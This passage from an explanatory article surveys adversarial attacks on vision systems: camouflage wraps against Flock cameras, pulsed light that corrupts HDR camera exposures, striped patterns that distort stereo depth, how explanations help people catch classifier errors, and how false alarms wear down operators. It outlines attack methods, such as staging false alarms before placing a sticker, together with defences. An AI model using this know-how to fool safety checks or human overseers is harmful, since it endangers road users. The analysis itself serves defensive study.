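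The reports don't give the number of passes, the distances or the camera's confidence in the fully wrapped car. They also don't mention a control test with a plain wrap over the body and windows, so covering the glass may have mattered more than the pattern. Neither article includes a reply from Flock. The day before the demonstration, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned about similar products in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). He wrote that there is no reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested pattern may stop working when the software changes.

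Carscoops says that the camera also uses details such as the wheels and the car's heat. If so, the failure of the body wrap is weak evidence that using several cues makes a system harder to fool. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that he had beaten every model he had tested but was still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once, which suggests that using a variety of models also helps the defender.

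### Attacks on the sensor

Some attacks corrupt the image before any software can check it. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright parts of a scene and long ones for the dark parts, and merge them into one high dynamic range (HDR) image. This works only if the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, shone a pulsing light at cameras so that some exposures received more light than others.

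The results varied by camera. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of matched brightness. Other cameras produced overexposed images. On a camera that doesn't merge exposures in this way, 27% of frames still lost at least half their brightness, but only 1% lost 80%.

Domeke and colleagues also tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in a parked car with the light three metres ahead. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and OpenPilot's display stopped showing either a clear path or a blocked one. They compared this only with the light switched off, so they can't separate the effect of the pulses from that of ordinary glare. In their simulations, the attack had little effect in daylight and weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance a car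 covers in 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h.

No later layer can recover a sign that the sensor failed to record. An uncertainty or temporal check could probably detect such a sudden change, but the car still could not read the sign.

Domeke and colleagues therefore put their own defence before the merging step, where it rejects any exposure with abnormal brightness. In 756 simulated night scenes, it rejected the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected an exposure from a clean scene. The median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. However, they corrupted only the longest of three exposures, so they did not test other patterns of corruption. Their unoptimised version also took 109 milliseconds per image, more than three times the time the car has for each frame. They did not test existing defences.

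Stereo cameras have a different weakness. A stereo system finds the same point in the images from two cameras and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance to the point is

distance = f × B / shift

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the cameras. Suppose f is 700 pixels and B is 12 centimetres. A point 10 metres away then shifts by 8.4 pixels. On a striped surface, the software may match one stripe with its neighbour. If that changes the shift by 4 pixels, the point will appear to be either 19 metres or 6.8 metres away.

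In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used repeating patterns to cause errors in depth estimates. On one commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They found a similar weakness in deep learning models that estimate depth. The attacker doesn't need to compute an adversarial example for a particular network. An ordinary fence can cause the same error with no attacker involved, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

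Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defences were ineffective. Their own defence uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress wrong depths. This approach addresses the cause directly, because several almost equally good matches indicate that the distance is ambiguous.

Adding another way of estimating depth from images may not be enough. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected almost 3,000 scenes in which flat surfaces look three-dimensional. These illusions fooled methods that use one camera, two cameras or many views. Yao and colleagues got better results by having a vision-language model choose between the single-camera and two-camera estimates, but this can help only where at least one estimate is right.

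Radar or LiDAR could confirm that an obstacle is there, but Domeke and colleagues point out that these sensors may not show what is on a sign or which traffic light is lit. A second kind of sensor may therefore add little defence against the altered stop sign.

### People who use explanations

When a system passes a doubtful case to a person, an explanation might help that person spot an error. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tested this with 160 people, 40 in each of four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw example images from the two candidate categories, and one saw both maps and examples. In 89 trials, each person looked at an image and guessed which of two labels a classifier had given it. The classifier was wrong in about two thirds of the trials. Half of these errors were on "natural adversarial"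 images, unaltered photographs that people label correctly but classifiers confidently mislabel.

Folke and colleagues report effects in log-odds. For natural adversarial images, saliency maps added 1.01 and examples added 0.46, but showing both added only 0.94 because their interaction was −0.53. The table converts the fitted effects into the chance that a typical participant predicts the label correctly.

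| Explanation shown | Classifier wrong, natural adversarial image | Classifier wrong, standard image | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency map | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label an image as they would, so their predictions were worse than chance when it was wrong. Saliency maps raised their accuracy in those cases to about chance. Adding examples gave no further benefit and made people more likely to expect an error when the classifier was right. Testing each explanation separately would have led a designer to expect the two together to do better than either.

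The drawbacks would be larger in practice because most classifiers are wrong much less often than in this experiment. Suppose a classifier errs on 100 of 10,000 images. At the rates in the table, saliency maps would help people predict about 23 more of the errors but also lead them to expect errors on about 260 more of the correctly classified images.

The experiment differs from an operator's job in two ways. An operator usually sees the label, and anyone who sees a stop sign labelled Speed Limit 45 can reject that label without a saliency map. Nobody had tampered with the experiment's images or maps, whereas an attacker who can forge a normal-looking map might persuade an operator to trust a wrong answer.

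People can catch an error only if they compare the image with the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues note that someone who asks a vision-language model about an altered photograph has no sign that the model is responding to content different from what they see. The photograph looks normal, and the answer sounds confident.

### What happens after an alarm

If a car can't trust its reading of a sign, it can slow down. At 50 km/h and 40 metres from the sign, it can stop before reaching it by braking at 2.4 m/s², which is fairly gentle. If it spends a second checking first, it must brake at 3.7 m/s². After two seconds it must brake at 7.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop. An early alarm that triggers gentle braking may therefore be safer than a more accurate one that comes later.

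Handing control to the driver also takes time. A driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand the problem will already have passed the sign.

Unnecessary braking is dangerous too, since the vehicle behind may not stop in time. Bhupathiraju and colleagues triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework with an attack lasting half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second. A rule that waits for three suspicious frames in a row would not have prevented this. Waiting for more than 15 would have, but the vehicle would then travel about 7 metres further before braking for a real obstacle.

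Attackers can also trigger a fallback without knowing how the system works. The Wyze camera switches on a spotlight or infrared light when visibility seems poor. The pulsing light triggered this response in all 10 trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes never did. Switching on a lamp is harmless, but the same attack could weaken the defences of a car that relaxes its alarm thresholds in poor visibility.

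False alarms also affect the people who have to respond to them. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) cites a Los Angeles police audit in which 32% of the cars Flock cameras flagged as stolen were false positives. It also describes how police detained a journalist after a camera wrongly flagged the car he was driving.

Most alarms about adversarial attacks would probably be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose one sign in 100,000 has been altered, and a check catches 90% of altered signs but also flags 1% of normal ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would then be real, and drivers and operators would soon learn to ignore them all. An attacker could speed this up by causing false alarms at a junction for a week before putting an adversarial sticker on a sign there.
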